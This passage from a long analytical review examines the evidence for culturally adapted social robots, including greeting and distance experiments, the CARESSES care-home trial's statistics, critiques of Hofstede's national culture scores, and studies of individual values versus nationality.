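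The greeting experiment offers some independent support. Japanese participants who did not know the Middle East felt clearly closer to the Japanese robot, by 0.61 points, while those who lived in Egypt or took an interest in the region felt equally close to both. On every other measure in the table, the familiar group slightly favoured the Arabic robot. They also showed very few negative signs with it, 0.08 per person compared with 0.78. Similarly, Egyptians who knew Japan returned 27 per cent of the Japanese robot's greetings but 8 per cent of the Arabic robot's.

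However, people who learn Arabic or travel to a German spring school choose to do so. They may already have been more open to foreign manners, in which case exposure would not be the cause. Trovato and colleagues mention that some of their participants were enthusiasts for the other culture. A better test would compare new arrivals with people who have lived in the country for years, or follow the same students over several months. If exposure matters, discomfort should fade with time.

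Familiarity also cannot explain the German result, because the Germans had no comparable experience of Japan and did not significantly prefer the individualist robot either. Perhaps the two styles were too alike, or the experiment was too small to detect a modest preference. Lim and colleagues warn that low statistical power is common in this field. Germany and Japan may also be too similar in individualism to show a clear effect. They are only 21 points apart on the older individualism scores, whereas the United States and China are 71 points apart. An experiment with American and Chinese participants, each in their own country, would test the principle more fairly.

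The students help distinguish the two explanations of why a match might help, because they were still Japanese but knew German conventions. Similarity alone would lead them to prefer the collectivist robot, whereas familiarity with both sets of norms would make them comfortable with either robot, as they were. A non-significant result is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Germans' preference for standard English over a German accent. It also suggests a practical problem for a robot that adapts to nationality. Mrs Christou, who has lived in Britain since she was twenty, may be just as comfortable with a British greeting as with a Greek Cypriot one.

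### A robot that asks passers-by for help

People in laboratory studies know that researchers are watching them. At the University of Manitoba, Sanoubari, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Good Robot Design or Machiavellian?*, had a robot called Sam ask for help from passers-by who had not signed up for an experiment. Sam learned a minimal amount about each person's background and adapted its story and text to match or mismatch it. The researchers then measured how long the person went on helping.

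People helped for significantly longer when Sam matched their background than when it did not. *A Machiavellian robot in the wild, exploiting the culture of passersby*, the resulting thesis, points out that such adaptation can happen without people's knowledge. This makes the result more convincing in one respect, since people who are unaware of the adaptation can hardly be trying to please the experimenter. This lack of awareness also led the researchers to question whether the design was manipulative.

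Minimal information about a person's background can easily mislead. Whenever Sam got someone's culture wrong, its "matched" version was really a mismatch, or the reverse. Such mistakes make the two conditions more alike, so the difference might have been larger with perfect information. But a statistically significant difference can still be small, and a few extra seconds would do little to help a robot finish its task.

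The experiment had no neutral robot, so it is unclear whether matching kept people there or mismatching sent them away. In the touch experiment with Chinese and Belgian participants, the difference seemed to come from the mismatch. If passers-by had helped a neutral Sam as much as the matched one, there would have been no reason to find out anything about them. The Manitoba group knew how to design a neutral style, because it included one in its online study of Indian and American viewers.

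Time spent helping doesn't measure comfort either, since someone may stay because they are enjoying the conversation or because the robot has made it awkward to leave. Because Sam adapted its story and text, the result supports matching what a robot says, not how it gestures or how close it stands.

### Gestures on their own

Shidujaman and Mi (2018) showed people from Bangladesh, China, Japan and Thailand greetings by a NAO robot and asked whether each gesture was general or from their own country. People often recognised their own country's gesture, and they saw it as the more positive greeting. This is one of the few comparisons between a matched gesture and a neutral one. But the question drew attention to the gesture's origin, and people may feel pleased at recognising their own custom in a way they would not when a robot greets them at a reception desk.

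Brito and colleagues (2019) found that culture had no significant effect on interaction with robots through gestures, except for gestures connected with music. This exception suggests that results on gesture vary because some gestures are learned conventions, while others are easy to interpret from the situation. Greetings such as a bow, a namaste or a hand on the heart are conventions, so culture should matter more for them than for gestures such as pointing at a door.

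Familiar conventions can also make a robot's face easier to read. Trovato used drawings by illustrators and cartoonists to give another version of KOBIAN separate "Western" and "Japanese" facial expressions. How well people recognised the robot's expressions varied by culture, and adding symbols from Japanese comics made them easier for Japanese people to recognise. The benefit was better understanding, which a designer could give more users by having the robot say what it means.

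Vannucci and colleagues (2019) had Japanese and Italian participants put Lego bricks into a box together with a robot. How quickly participants adapted to the robot's pace did not seem to depend on their culture. The study did not test whether people prefer a robot whose speed matches their culture. Still, if people from both countries adjust without difficulty, a designer has little reason to give the robot separate speeds for Japan and Italy.

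These two results make it less likely that every robot movement needs a different version for each country. They don't prove that culture has no effect, because a small study can miss a real difference.

More recent work has not separated the behaviours. In *Developing a framework to examine the importance of cultures in Human-Robot Interactions*, an undergraduate project at the University of Birmingham, Cheung (2024) had 15 people meet robots in a simulated office. The robots adapted their language, gestures, hospitality and movement to participants from China, Hong Kong and England. Participants responded well, but the cultural signals needed to be clearer for people to recognise them. Because the four behaviours changed together and there were so few participants, the study cannot show which of them people liked.

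### Which behaviours have the best support

The evidence is strongest for greeting users in their own language with a familiar gesture. Egyptians and Japanese people rated such a greeting higher, frowned less and answered more often. The language probably accounted for much of the effect. A designer with limited time would therefore do better to translate the greeting than to animate a different bow for each country. Translation requires knowing which language the person speaks, not any of Hofstede's scores.

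The clearest correct prediction from Hofstede's individualism dimension is that Germans would stand farther from a robot than Arabs would. However, the Argentinians did not fit the pattern, and people showed no preference for the matched distance when the robots approached them. Instead of matching distance to culture, a robot could stop a little farther away than most people need and let them come closer if they wish.

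## What did the care-home trial and the reviews of the field find?

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes, too short to show whether adaptation has lasting benefits for users. The CARESSES project (Culture-Aware Robots and Environmental Sensor Systems for Elderly Support) tried to find out by giving care-home residents a robot for two weeks. It began in January 2017 with funding from the European Commission and the Japanese government. Its nine partners included nursing researchers, roboticists, a care-home company and SoftBank Robotics, which makes Pepper.

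### From imaginary scenes to a knowledge base

The project's nursing experts extracted rules from imaginary scenes such as those about Mrs Christou and Mrs Yamada. *Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care* (Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2018) gives eight examples. Each rule includes a situation, a cultural group, something to do or talk about, and an estimate of how likely it is to suit a member of that group. When the robot nods, it moves its head up and down for an English user and from side to side for an Indian one. In the afternoon it can invite a Japanese user to sing, ask an English woman whether she belongs to a bridge or book club, or ask an Indian user about Hindi films. Some rules apply to everyone, such as asking permission before entering a bedroom.

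The rules went into a three-layer knowledge base, which Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues (2019) describe in *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*. The first layer contains concepts that any culture might need, such as films, actors and greetings. The second contains estimates for each culture, such as how likely an Indian person is to enjoy Bollywood films. The third contains what the robot has learned about the individual. The first layer has to cover much more than the rules because, as Sgorbissa and colleagues point out, a robot that knows only Indian films is little use to an Indian user who dislikes them and loves Clint Eastwood.

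The robot treats each cultural estimate as a guess and asks the user to confirm it. If an Indian user says that she doesn't care for films, the robot becomes less likely to mention them again. A Bayesian network also carries each answer over to related topics. For example, suppose that the robot gives an English resident a 90 per cent chance of fitting the English profile and a 10 per cent chance of fitting the Japanese one. Suppose also that 10 per cent of people with the English profile like sumo wrestling, and 60 per cent of those with the Japanese profile (all invented numbers). If the resident says she likes sumo, the chance that the Japanese profile fits her becomes

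(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4.

The robot is now more likely to ask her about Japanese food or films as well.

Hofstede's scores played only a small part. According to *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, the designers based the robot's initial attitude to users on his data and added information about each cultural group. Sgorbissa and colleagues also report that his work informed the imaginary scenes. But they list the scenes, experts' observations and published literature as the sources for their eight rules, and country scores could not supply conversation topics such as bridge or Bollywood. Bruno and colleagues considered such scores hard to apply outside narrow areas such as interpersonal distance. The trial therefore tested cultural adaptation in general rather than Hofstede's model.

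### Two robots that both learned

To test the cultural knowledge, Recchiuto and colleagues used a control robot that had the same functions as the adapted one but lacked this knowledge. They did not want to make the control robot deliberately bad, because a fair trial requires uncertainty about which version is better. They also worried that a "neutral" robot would have its designers' manners.

The researchers made the control robot choose topics, greetings and suggestions at random, with every probability set to 0.5. The adapted robot used a separate probability for each one. For an Indian user, the probabilities for topics connected with religion ranged from 0.007 to 0.84.

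A demonstration with an imaginary English woman, Mrs Smith, shows how the adapted robot differs from the control. The control robot greets her with "Namaste auntie", comes close and speaks loudly. It offers her the Japanese film *Rashomon* and later asks whether she likes Japanese food. The adapted robot waves, keeps its distance and asks whether it should call her Mrs Smith, since older English people usually prefer their surname. It suggests *The Ladykillers*, a British comedy she loves. The control robot also lets her watch it, but she has to search through a list first.

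The control robot was therefore not neutral. Some of its guesses suited the user and others came from the wrong culture, so if residents had preferred the adapted robot, the control robot's mistakes might have been the reason. The control robot also used only general sentences and stopped each topic at a fixed level of detail, while the adapted robot could go from Hinduism to festivals to Diwali. Residents might prefer a robot that could say more, even if the extra detail had nothing to do with their culture.

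Both robots also adapted to each resident. If a resident disliked football, either robot remembered this and tried other sports. The control robot lacked only the Bayesian network that applied an answer about one topic to related topics. Recchiuto and colleagues expected the two robots to choose similar topics and actions after enough time with the same person, so the difference between them should have shrunk as the trial went on.

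The trial did not adapt language or distance to the residents' cultures, though both matter in earlier research. The robots spoke English to both the English and the Indian residents, although language probably explained much of the benefit of a matched greeting. Distance is the behaviour that designers have linked most directly to Hofstede's scores. Researchers placed the robot within about a metre of each resident, let the resident choose how close it should be, and left it there.

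### Thirty-three residents

In *The CARESSES study protocol*, Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues (2020) planned for 45 residents, 15 from each culture. They could not calculate how many people they needed, because nobody knew how large a change would matter to residents. For testing, they had two robots for 20 weeks in England and three robots for 12 weeks in Japan.

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2019, staff at eight care homes in England and one in Japan nominated 134 residents. After screening, 99 remained, and 45 of them agreed to take part. The most common reason for refusing was tiredness. Ten participants dropped out before the tests began, and two more, both with the control robot, left after one or two sessions.

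Of the 33 who finished, 15 identified mainly with English culture, 15 with Indian culture and only three with Japanese culture. Their average age was 82. The researchers excluded people with severe dementia or frailty, so the results may not apply to many care-home residents.

The researchers randomly assigned residents to the adapted robot (12 finished), the control robot (11) or usual care alone (10). Each robot user had six sessions over two weeks, each lasting up to three hours. They could talk to Pepper, play games, watch videos, listen to music or call their families. The robot worked without a human operator, although researchers watched by video from nearby in case something went wrong. The researchers left out medication reminders for ethical reasons. Residents with a robot did not know which version they had.

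Before and after the two weeks, residents answered a health survey scored from 0 to 100 and a loneliness questionnaire scored from 8 to 32. Robot users also rated the robot's cultural competence from 0 to 28 after each week. The table shows how the average scores changed.

| | Adapted robot | Control robot | No robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
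| Mental health overall | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
| Loneliness (lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's cultural competence | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

### Was having a robot better than having none?

The groups differed significantly only in emotional wellbeing. Allowing for starting scores, residents with the adapted robot had better emotional wellbeing at the end than those with no robot (F = 6.614, p = .019), as did the two robot groups combined (F = 5.128, p = .031). F compares the variation explained by the grouping with the variation left over, so a larger value means a clearer difference. Physical health and loneliness did not change significantly.

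Neither result isolates the effect of cultural adaptation, because the comparison group had no robot. The averages suggest that adaptation accounts for the smaller part of the difference. Emotional wellbeing rose by 6.3 points with the adapted robot and 0.7 points with the control robot, and fell by 15.2 points with no robot. The gap between the adapted robot and no robot was therefore 21.5 points, of which only 5.6 points separated the two robots.

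Most of the gap comes from the decline among residents without a robot. The standard deviation of their scores also rose from 13 to 30, which suggests that a few of the ten got much worse while others did not. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these residents may have been upset to see their neighbours get a robot. Robot users also received more attention from the researchers, who set up the equipment, trained them and helped with problems. The trial cannot separate the benefit of this attention from that of the robot.

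Another reason for caution is that the researchers compared the adapted robot with usual care on twelve measures. If the robot had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 per cent. Several measures overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but one significant result in twelve is still weak evidence. Earlier research on care robots gives only modest support. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite two reviews of studies of robots for older people, many of which tested the robot seal Paro. Both reviews reported encouraging individual findings but no significant benefit when they pooled the results.

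### Did the cultural knowledge help?

Answering this requires a direct comparison of the two robots. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report one for emotional wellbeing, but they do for how far emotional problems limited residents' usual activities. The average score fell significantly with the control robot, from 87.9 to 60.6, and rose from 86.1 to 90.3 with the adapted robot. The difference between the robots just missed significance (F = 3.792, p = .066).

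This result is the trial's best evidence for cultural adaptation, but it depends on very few answers. The scale has three yes-or-no questions, so the control group gave 33 answers each time, and its decline amounts to a net change of nine answers. It is also hard to see why a poorly chosen greeting or film would make residents much less able to carry on with their usual activities.

The result for overall mental health is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The text gives F = 3.836 (p = .065) for the comparison between the two robots, and F = 4.249 (p = .054) for the adapted robot against usual care. But the table for the adapted robot against usual care lists 3.836. The table also gives an effect size, partial eta squared, which makes it possible to check. With one grouping variable and one starting score, it should equal

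F / (F + number of people − 3).

For the 22 people in the comparison with usual care, this is 3.836 / 22.836 = 0.168, which matches the table. For the 23 robot users, it would be 0.161. The table is therefore probably right, and the text may have swapped the two results. Neither result is significant, whichever comparison it belongs to.

Loneliness, however, fell slightly more with the control robot (1.6 points) than with the adapted one (0.6 points). But the control group was lonelier at the start and so had more room to improve.

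Residents' ratings of cultural competence come closest to what the designers were trying to change. After two weeks, the adapted robot averaged 22.42 (standard deviation 2.91) and the control robot 21.27 (standard deviation 4.00). The combined standard deviation is about 3.47, so the standardised difference is

d = (22.42 − 21.27) / 3.47 ≈ 0.33.

By convention this is a small to medium effect. Its standard error with groups of 12 and 11 is about 0.42, which gives a rough 95 per cent interval of

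0.33 ± 1.96 × 0.42, or from −0.5 to 1.15.

The data therefore fit a large advantage for the adapted robot, no advantage at all, or a moderate disadvantage. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.33, a trial would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.33² ≈ 144 people

in each group, or 288 in total. On average, only four residents per care home were eligible and willing, so the researchers would have needed about 72 homes. With two robots and two weeks per resident, the testing would have taken five and a half years.

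In the totals Papadopoulos and colleagues report, the adapted robot's rating rose by 1.59 points between the first and second weeks and the control's rose by 1.82, yet they write that the adapted robot's rating improved more. Both robots were learning residents' preferences during that time, and residents were getting used to them, so either could explain the rise.

Residents gave the control robot a surprisingly high rating, 19.45 out of 28, after a week in which it chose greetings and topics at random. They may have been polite, or may not have connected an odd film suggestion with their culture. They may also have cared more about being asked for their preferences, which both robots did, than about how good the first guess was. If so, a designer could get much of the benefit without a knowledge base for each culture.

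The knowledge base might still help a robot learn a user's preferences faster. Bruno and colleagues hypothesised that a robot needs fewer interactions to do this if it knows the user's national culture, and they carried out an early test of their framework with 159 Italian and German volunteers and 122 habits, attitudes and social norms. The care-home trial could have missed faster learning because it measured only how residents felt and what they thought of the robot, neither of which would necessarily improve.

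### Fifty studies that are hard to combine

The trial's small size is typical of the field. Lim and colleagues conclude that varied methods and low statistical power in the fifty studies they reviewed limit how far the findings apply to other people and robots. They also criticise the lack of theory to connect the results.

The studies vary so much that they are difficult to compare, let alone average. In one, 360 American and Japanese participants saw photographs of NAO, and in another, 731 people saw silhouettes of robots. In others, people met a robot rabbit, a group of "sociable trash robots" or an android that looked like a woman. Some studies measured general attitudes, and others measured trust, distance or the ability to recognise a robot's emotions. Several did not report participants' ages, although age can matter as much as nationality. If two studies have different results for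 Japanese users, the cause could be the robot, the question or the participants.

Low statistical power hides real effects and exaggerates the ones that researchers detect. In a trial the size of CARESSES, the two robots' ratings for cultural competence would have to differ by about 3 points to be significant. If the true difference were 1.15 points, any significant advantage found in such a trial would be more than twice the true one. Small studies with significant results are also more likely to be published than those without, so the literature can overstate how effective cultural adaptation is.

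### Ninety-five studies, mostly of nationality

In 2026, researchers at the University of Genoa, which coordinated CARESSES, published a scoping review, a survey of what a field has studied. Two of its three authors had worked on CARESSES. The team screened 588 papers on culture and social robots and kept 95. These were published between 2007 and 2023, so the review covers little work on robots that use language models.

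The Genoa researchers found that most studies used a participant's country of origin as a stand-in for culture, while others used Hofstede's categories, religion or continent. The researchers admit that nationality is a crude substitute, but it is easy to record and lets other teams repeat a study. It can also mislead. One study found no significant cultural differences between older Israelis and Austrians who used a small care robot, but many of the Israelis had Austrian or German ancestry. CARESSES avoided this problem by asking residents which culture they mainly identified with.

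Grouping countries into East and West does not work well either. In a survey about robots for care homes, American and Chinese respondents gave similar answers, while Indian respondents had distinct preferences. Some studies found Japanese people more positive about robots than Westerners, and others found them less so. Few of the 95 papers tried to explain the differences they reported.

Most of the papers also do not test adaptation. The largest group, 39 papers, covers trust in robots and general preferences about them. Only 21 are classed as studies of robots whose speech or movements take account of culture, and not all of those robots adapted. In one study, an avatar spoke English or Korean but otherwise behaved identically. The CARESSES trial is not among the 95 papers, possibly because the search terms included "cultural differences" and "cultural background" but not "cultural competence".

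The type of measurement seems to affect the results. In a 2022 study, Japanese participants showed more positive attitudes to robots than Dutch participants on a questionnaire, but not on an indirect test that did not ask for their opinions. The Genoa researchers suggest that explicit questions lead people to draw on their culture when they answer. If they are right, the field's reliance on questionnaires makes culture look more important than it is when people use a robot.

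Despite these problems, the Genoa researchers conclude that designers should take culture into account to improve interaction and trust. They also defend culture as a useful shortcut for a robot that knows little about its user. Their evidence is weaker than they suggest. For example, they count the distance experiment with Arabs and Germans as support, although participants showed no overall preference for the culturally matched distance.

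Neither review calculated an average effect of cultural adaptation, and an average would mean little because the studies differ so much. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a review of robots that combine speech with touch, draws a more cautious conclusion than the Genoa researchers do. It states that culture matters, but that it is unclear how and in which situations culture affects whether people accept a social robot.

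## Can a national average describe the person in front of the robot?

Adapting a robot to a user's nationality depends on two assumptions. The first is that Hofstede's scores correctly describe how, say, Germans and Indians differ in what they want from a robot. The second is that this difference is large compared with the differences among Germans. If it isn't, even accurate scores will be nearly useless for predicting what an individual German wants.

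### Do the scores predict how populations see robots?

Homburg and Merkle tested Hofstede's model directly in *A Cross-Country Comparison of Attitudes toward Humanoid Robots* (2019). They showed 610 people in Germany, the United States and India a picture of Pepper and asked what a service robot can typically do. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much empathy, expertise and reliability they expected, and how far they would trust the robot.

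The researchers based their predictions mainly on two dimensions, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity. They predicted that people in countries with high uncertainty avoidance would doubt an unfamiliar technology, and so would expect less expertise and reliability from a robot and trust it less. They predicted that people in masculine countries would also trust a robot less, and would attribute less empathy to it because women tend to be more empathetic than men.

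| | India | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance (country score) | 40 | 46 | 65 |
| Masculinity (country score) | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Empathy | 5.22 | 3.98 | 3.39 |
| Expertise | 5.48 | 5.16 | 5.15 |
| Reliability | 5.50 | 5.14 | 4.91 |
| Trust | 5.48 | 4.64 | 4.48 |

Homburg and Merkle report that the results supported every hypothesis. Indians gave the highest ratings and Germans the lowest, but the gaps between the countries don't match the gaps in their uncertainty avoidance scores. Germany and the United States are 19 points apart, yet their trust ratings differ by only 0.16, while the United States and India are 6 points apart and their trust ratings differ by 0.84. Germans and Americans also expected practically the same expertise, although Homburg and Merkle had predicted that Germans would expect less.

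India and Germany differ by only 10 points on Hofstede's masculinity dimension, but their empathy ratings differ by 1.83. If ratings fell at that rate as masculinity rose, the predicted rating for Japan, which scores 29 points above Germany, would be about −1.9 on a scale that starts at 1. Homburg and Merkle suspect that other major factors influence empathy ratings.

The difference between countries may partly reflect how the researchers collected the data. Germans and Americans filled in paper questionnaires in places such as shopping malls and train stations, while Indians answered through Mechanical Turk. People who earn money from online tasks may be more comfortable with technology than people recruited in public places. Age was also strongly correlated with the ratings (−0.64), with older participants expecting less empathy. If the Indian participants were younger, that could explain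 part of the difference. Because India has the lowest score on both dimensions, anything that made the Indian participants more enthusiastic would have appeared to confirm all the hypotheses.

Homburg and Merkle's literature review includes a 2010 experiment in which Germans trusted a robot less than Chinese and Korean participants did, and a 2008 experiment in which Americans trusted robots more than Chinese participants did. Germany and the United States both score higher than China on individualism and uncertainty avoidance, so neither dimension alone can explain why Germans and Americans differed from Chinese participants in opposite directions.

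The conflicting findings about Japan pose a similar problem. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Japanese participants worried more than American and Dutch participants about robots' effect on society. In a follow-up, Japanese participants worried instead about the emotional side of interacting with robots. Japan's country scores were the same throughout, so the scores can't explain why the results changed.

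A recent comparison fits the scores better, though its researchers did not use them. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese people after showing them a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre high and describing an encounter with it in public. Japanese participants reported more fear, slightly less trust and slightly less willingness to accept such robots in their city (5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.74 for the Germans). Japan's higher uncertainty avoidance score (92, compared with Germany's 65) would predict this. But the Germans also had more experience with robots, which could also explain these differences. The two groups gave the robot similar ratings for warmth, although Japan scores 29 points higher on masculinity.

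The differences were also small. The test results make it possible to calculate the share of the variation that lies between the two countries:

t² / (t² + degrees of freedom),

where t is the size of the difference relative to its uncertainty. For acceptance t is 2.01, which gives about 1 per cent. Emotional threat, where t is 5.20, showed the largest difference, and even there the share is only about 7 per cent. The rest of the variation is among Germans and among Japanese people.

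In *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots*, Korn, Akalin and Gouveia (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia about the roles, abilities and appearance they wanted in a robot. Preferences differed even between countries with similar cultural backgrounds, and participants' attitudes to tradition and innovation did not fully explain the differences. The fuzzy-logic framework that chose conversational distances used a single individualism score of 38 for Arab countries, so it would treat an Egyptian and a Saudi user alike.

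Başer, Kozak and Büyükbeşe (2025), in *We Shape Our Tools and Thereafter They Shape Us*, found positive attitudes to robots among 302 Turkish participants and concluded that Turkey's cultural dimensions had not had the negative effect they expected. Turkey scores high on uncertainty avoidance, but Hofstede's scores are relative. They predict only that Turks will like robots less than people in lower-scoring countries do, which a survey of one country cannot test. The paper also describes a study of automated financial advisers in which Hofstede's scores failed more clearly. Other people's opinions influenced willingness to use these advisers more among Americans and Britons than among the Portuguese, the reverse of what individualism scores would suggest.

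AI agents without bodies raise similar difficulties. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with versions of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a person's name, replied at varying speeds and wrote in a warm, informal style. Participants wrote more to it than to the plainest version, but did not entrust it with more points in a game.

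Results differed between countries. Humanlike design raised the trust Brazilians reported, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that looked humanlike but kept a factual tone. The researchers call these country results exploratory. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and there were 108 tests across six outcomes, three comparisons and six countries, about five of which would be significant by chance.

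Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not test Hofstede's model, and its scores do not obviously explain their results. Brazil and Japan are close on individualism (38 and 46), and both score high on uncertainty avoidance (76 and 92). They are far apart on masculinity (49 and 95), so a designer could pick that dimension afterwards to fit the results. In a preliminary study of ten countries, the chatbot seemed less humanlike to people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea than to people in the other six, which included India, Nigeria and Brazil. The United States scores 91 on individualism and South Korea 18, so this grouping has more to do with national wealth than with individualism.

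Some reactions may not vary by country. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (2024) describes a replication in Singapore of an Italian experiment with the humanoid robot iCub. After the robot behaved in a humanlike way, participants were more likely to explain its actions in terms of intentions, whatever their nationality.

### The dispute over the IBM data

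If the scores measure national culture poorly, that would help explain their mixed record with robots. Brendan McSweeney made the best-known case against them in *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002). The IBM survey collected more than 100,000 questionnaires, but some countries contributed very few. Only six countries had more than 1,000 respondents in both rounds, and fifteen had fewer than 200, including Pakistan, which had 37 in the first round.

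The formula for power distance quoted earlier, from the 2013 questionnaire, gives an idea of how much this matters. If answers have a standard deviation of one point and the four questions are independent, a sample of 37 people gives a score with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(2 × 35² + 2 × 25²) / √37 ≈ 20 points

in either direction. That is more than the 14 points between Japan and the United States on this dimension.

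McSweeney also objected that IBM employees do not represent their countries, however many of them answer. Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that they did not need to, because he was measuring differences between countries. Samples that were alike in other respects would reveal those differences. The argument can be written as

measured difference = true difference + (bias in country A − bias in country B),

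where the bias is the gap between IBM's employees and the national average. If IBM employees everywhere were, say, equally more individualistic than their compatriots, the biases would cancel out. But around 1970 an IBM engineer was probably a more unusual person in Pakistan than in the United States. Where the bias differs, so does the error in the score, and a larger sample does not correct it.

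Hofstede's stronger defence was evidence from outside IBM. In the early 1970s he gave some of the questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who were attending courses at a Swiss business school. They worked for other organisations and all answered in English, yet the main differences between countries reappeared, so it was unlikely that the translations or IBM itself had caused them. He accused McSweeney of ignoring this evidence and the many correlations with other national data.

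These correlations show that the scores measure something real about countries, though not necessarily their culture. Some are with national wealth, and Hofstede accepted that a correlation could reflect a cause, an effect or a hidden third factor. He also acknowledged that later surveys usually confirmed most of the dimensions, but not always the same ones. McSweeney was not persuaded, and in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) he again questioned the validity of the measurements and the samples.

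Rachel Baskerville objected to equating nations with cultures in *Hofstede Never Studied Culture* (2003), citing an anthropological encyclopedia that lists 35 cultures in 14 Middle Eastern countries and 81 in 32 Western European ones. Hofstede had already conceded to earlier critics that nations were not the best units, but argued that they were usually the only ones available and "better than nothing". That defence is reasonable for comparing national statistics but weaker for designing a robot, because a robot can ask its user questions.

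Hofstede's reply to McSweeney also distinguishes practices from values. In the 1980s he studied 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands and found that they differed strongly in their practices but only weakly in their values. He concluded that shared practices hold a multinational such as IBM together, even when its employees' values differ. Greetings and conversational distances are practices too, so a robot's user can follow local manners without sharing local values.

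Hofstede told new students that culture does not exist. He meant that culture and its dimensions are constructs, which researchers should drop or replace if they do not explain and predict behaviour. He also wrote that "at times my supporters worry me more than my critics". By his standard, the surveys about robots give designers only weak grounds for using the scores.

### From countries to people

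Even perfect country scores would not describe individuals. Inferring something about a person from a statistic about a group is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 United States census. States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), yet foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12). The correlations had opposite signs because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

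A robot commits the fallacy if it treats every Japanese user as having an individualism score of 46. A less obvious form of the fallacy is to assume that answers that rise and fall together across national averages also do so across individuals. Even if countries where employees fear contradicting their bosses also tend to have more autocratic bosses, the most fearful employee in an office may not prefer to take orders. A designer who gives a user a "power distance" score may therefore be describing a trait that individuals do not have.

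Paul Spector, Cary Cooper and Kate Sparks tested this in 2001 with a 1994 version of Hofstede's questionnaire, using samples from more than twenty countries and provinces. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far a set of questions reflects one thing. For k questions with an average correlation of r, it is approximately

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

and researchers usually want at least 0.70. Four questions reach that level if their average correlation is about 0.37. Most of Hofstede's scales fell short.

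Hofstede replied that the questionnaire was designed to compare countries, so its consistency among individuals was irrelevant. This is a fair defence of his own research, but it also means that nobody should program a robot with one user's scores from the questionnaire. Spector and his co-authors also found weak consistency when they analysed country averages. Hofstede objected that their samples were poorly matched, but this finding is harder for him to dismiss.

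Other researchers have written questionnaires that measure similar values in individuals. In a 2010 meta-analysis of Hofstede's four original dimensions, Vas Taras, Bradley Kirkman and Piers Steel combined 598 studies covering more than 200,000 people. At the individual level, the average correlation between values and outcomes such as attitudes and behaviour at work was 0.18, so values accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation (0.18 squared). Values predicted emotions best, then attitudes, then behaviour, and job performance least well. They predicted some outcomes, such as commitment to an employer, better than personality or demographics did, and others worse.

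The same three researchers published a further meta-analysis of 558 studies in 2016. They found that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries and only about 20 per cent between them. If so, a person's country correlates with their values at about √0.20 ≈ 0.45. As far as country influences an outcome through these values, its correlation with that outcome would be only about

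0.45 × 0.18 ≈ 0.08.

Country can also matter in other ways, through language, law or familiar customs, but Hofstede's scores do not measure those.

### Throwing a ball to a robot

Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021), in *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots*, used an online ball game to compare nationality with individual values. They analysed data from 57 English and 58 Chinese participants, who first answered questions about their own collectivism from a scale that adapts Hofstede's dimensions to individuals. Each participant then played with two on-screen figures, a man named Davide and the robot iCub. Whenever participants received the ball, they had half a second to choose whom to throw it to. The researchers treated throws to iCub as a sign that a participant included the robot socially.

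More collectivist participants threw the ball to the robot more often (p < 0.001), and this link did not differ significantly between the English and Chinese participants. A collectivist English participant was therefore more likely to include the robot than an individualist one, but a robot that adapted only to nationality would treat them the same way.

The effect was modest. With a coefficient of 0.15, each additional point of collectivism multiplied the odds of choosing the robot by e^0.15 ≈ 1.16. Someone who would otherwise throw to the robot 50 times in 100 would do so about 54 times with one more point of collectivism. The researchers also discarded 43 per cent of the throws because participants had pressed a key within a tenth of a second, too fast to be reacting to the ball.

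The results do not fully support the paper's title. Marchesi and colleagues report no figure for the effect of nationality itself on the throws. They report only that collectivism had a similar effect in both groups, which could be true even if one group favoured the robot more overall. Nationality did matter elsewhere in the study. Chinese participants saw the robot and the man as less close to each other than English participants did, and nationality accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in these ratings. Chinese participants who attributed more of a mind to robots also threw the ball to iCub less often, but English participants showed no such pattern.

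A newer experiment removed nationality from the comparison. Roselli, Lapomarda and colleagues (2026), in *Culture and anthropomorphism towards robots in middle school students*, had pupils aged 11 to 14 at Italian-speaking schools play the game with an experimenter and a NAO robot that sat beside them and pressed its own buttons. Among the 74 pupils whose games the researchers could analyse, more collectivist pupils again chose the robot more often. Each point on the scale multiplied the odds of choosing the robot by 1.10, a barely significant result. A robot that assigned Italy's scores to all these pupils could not have predicted any differences between them.

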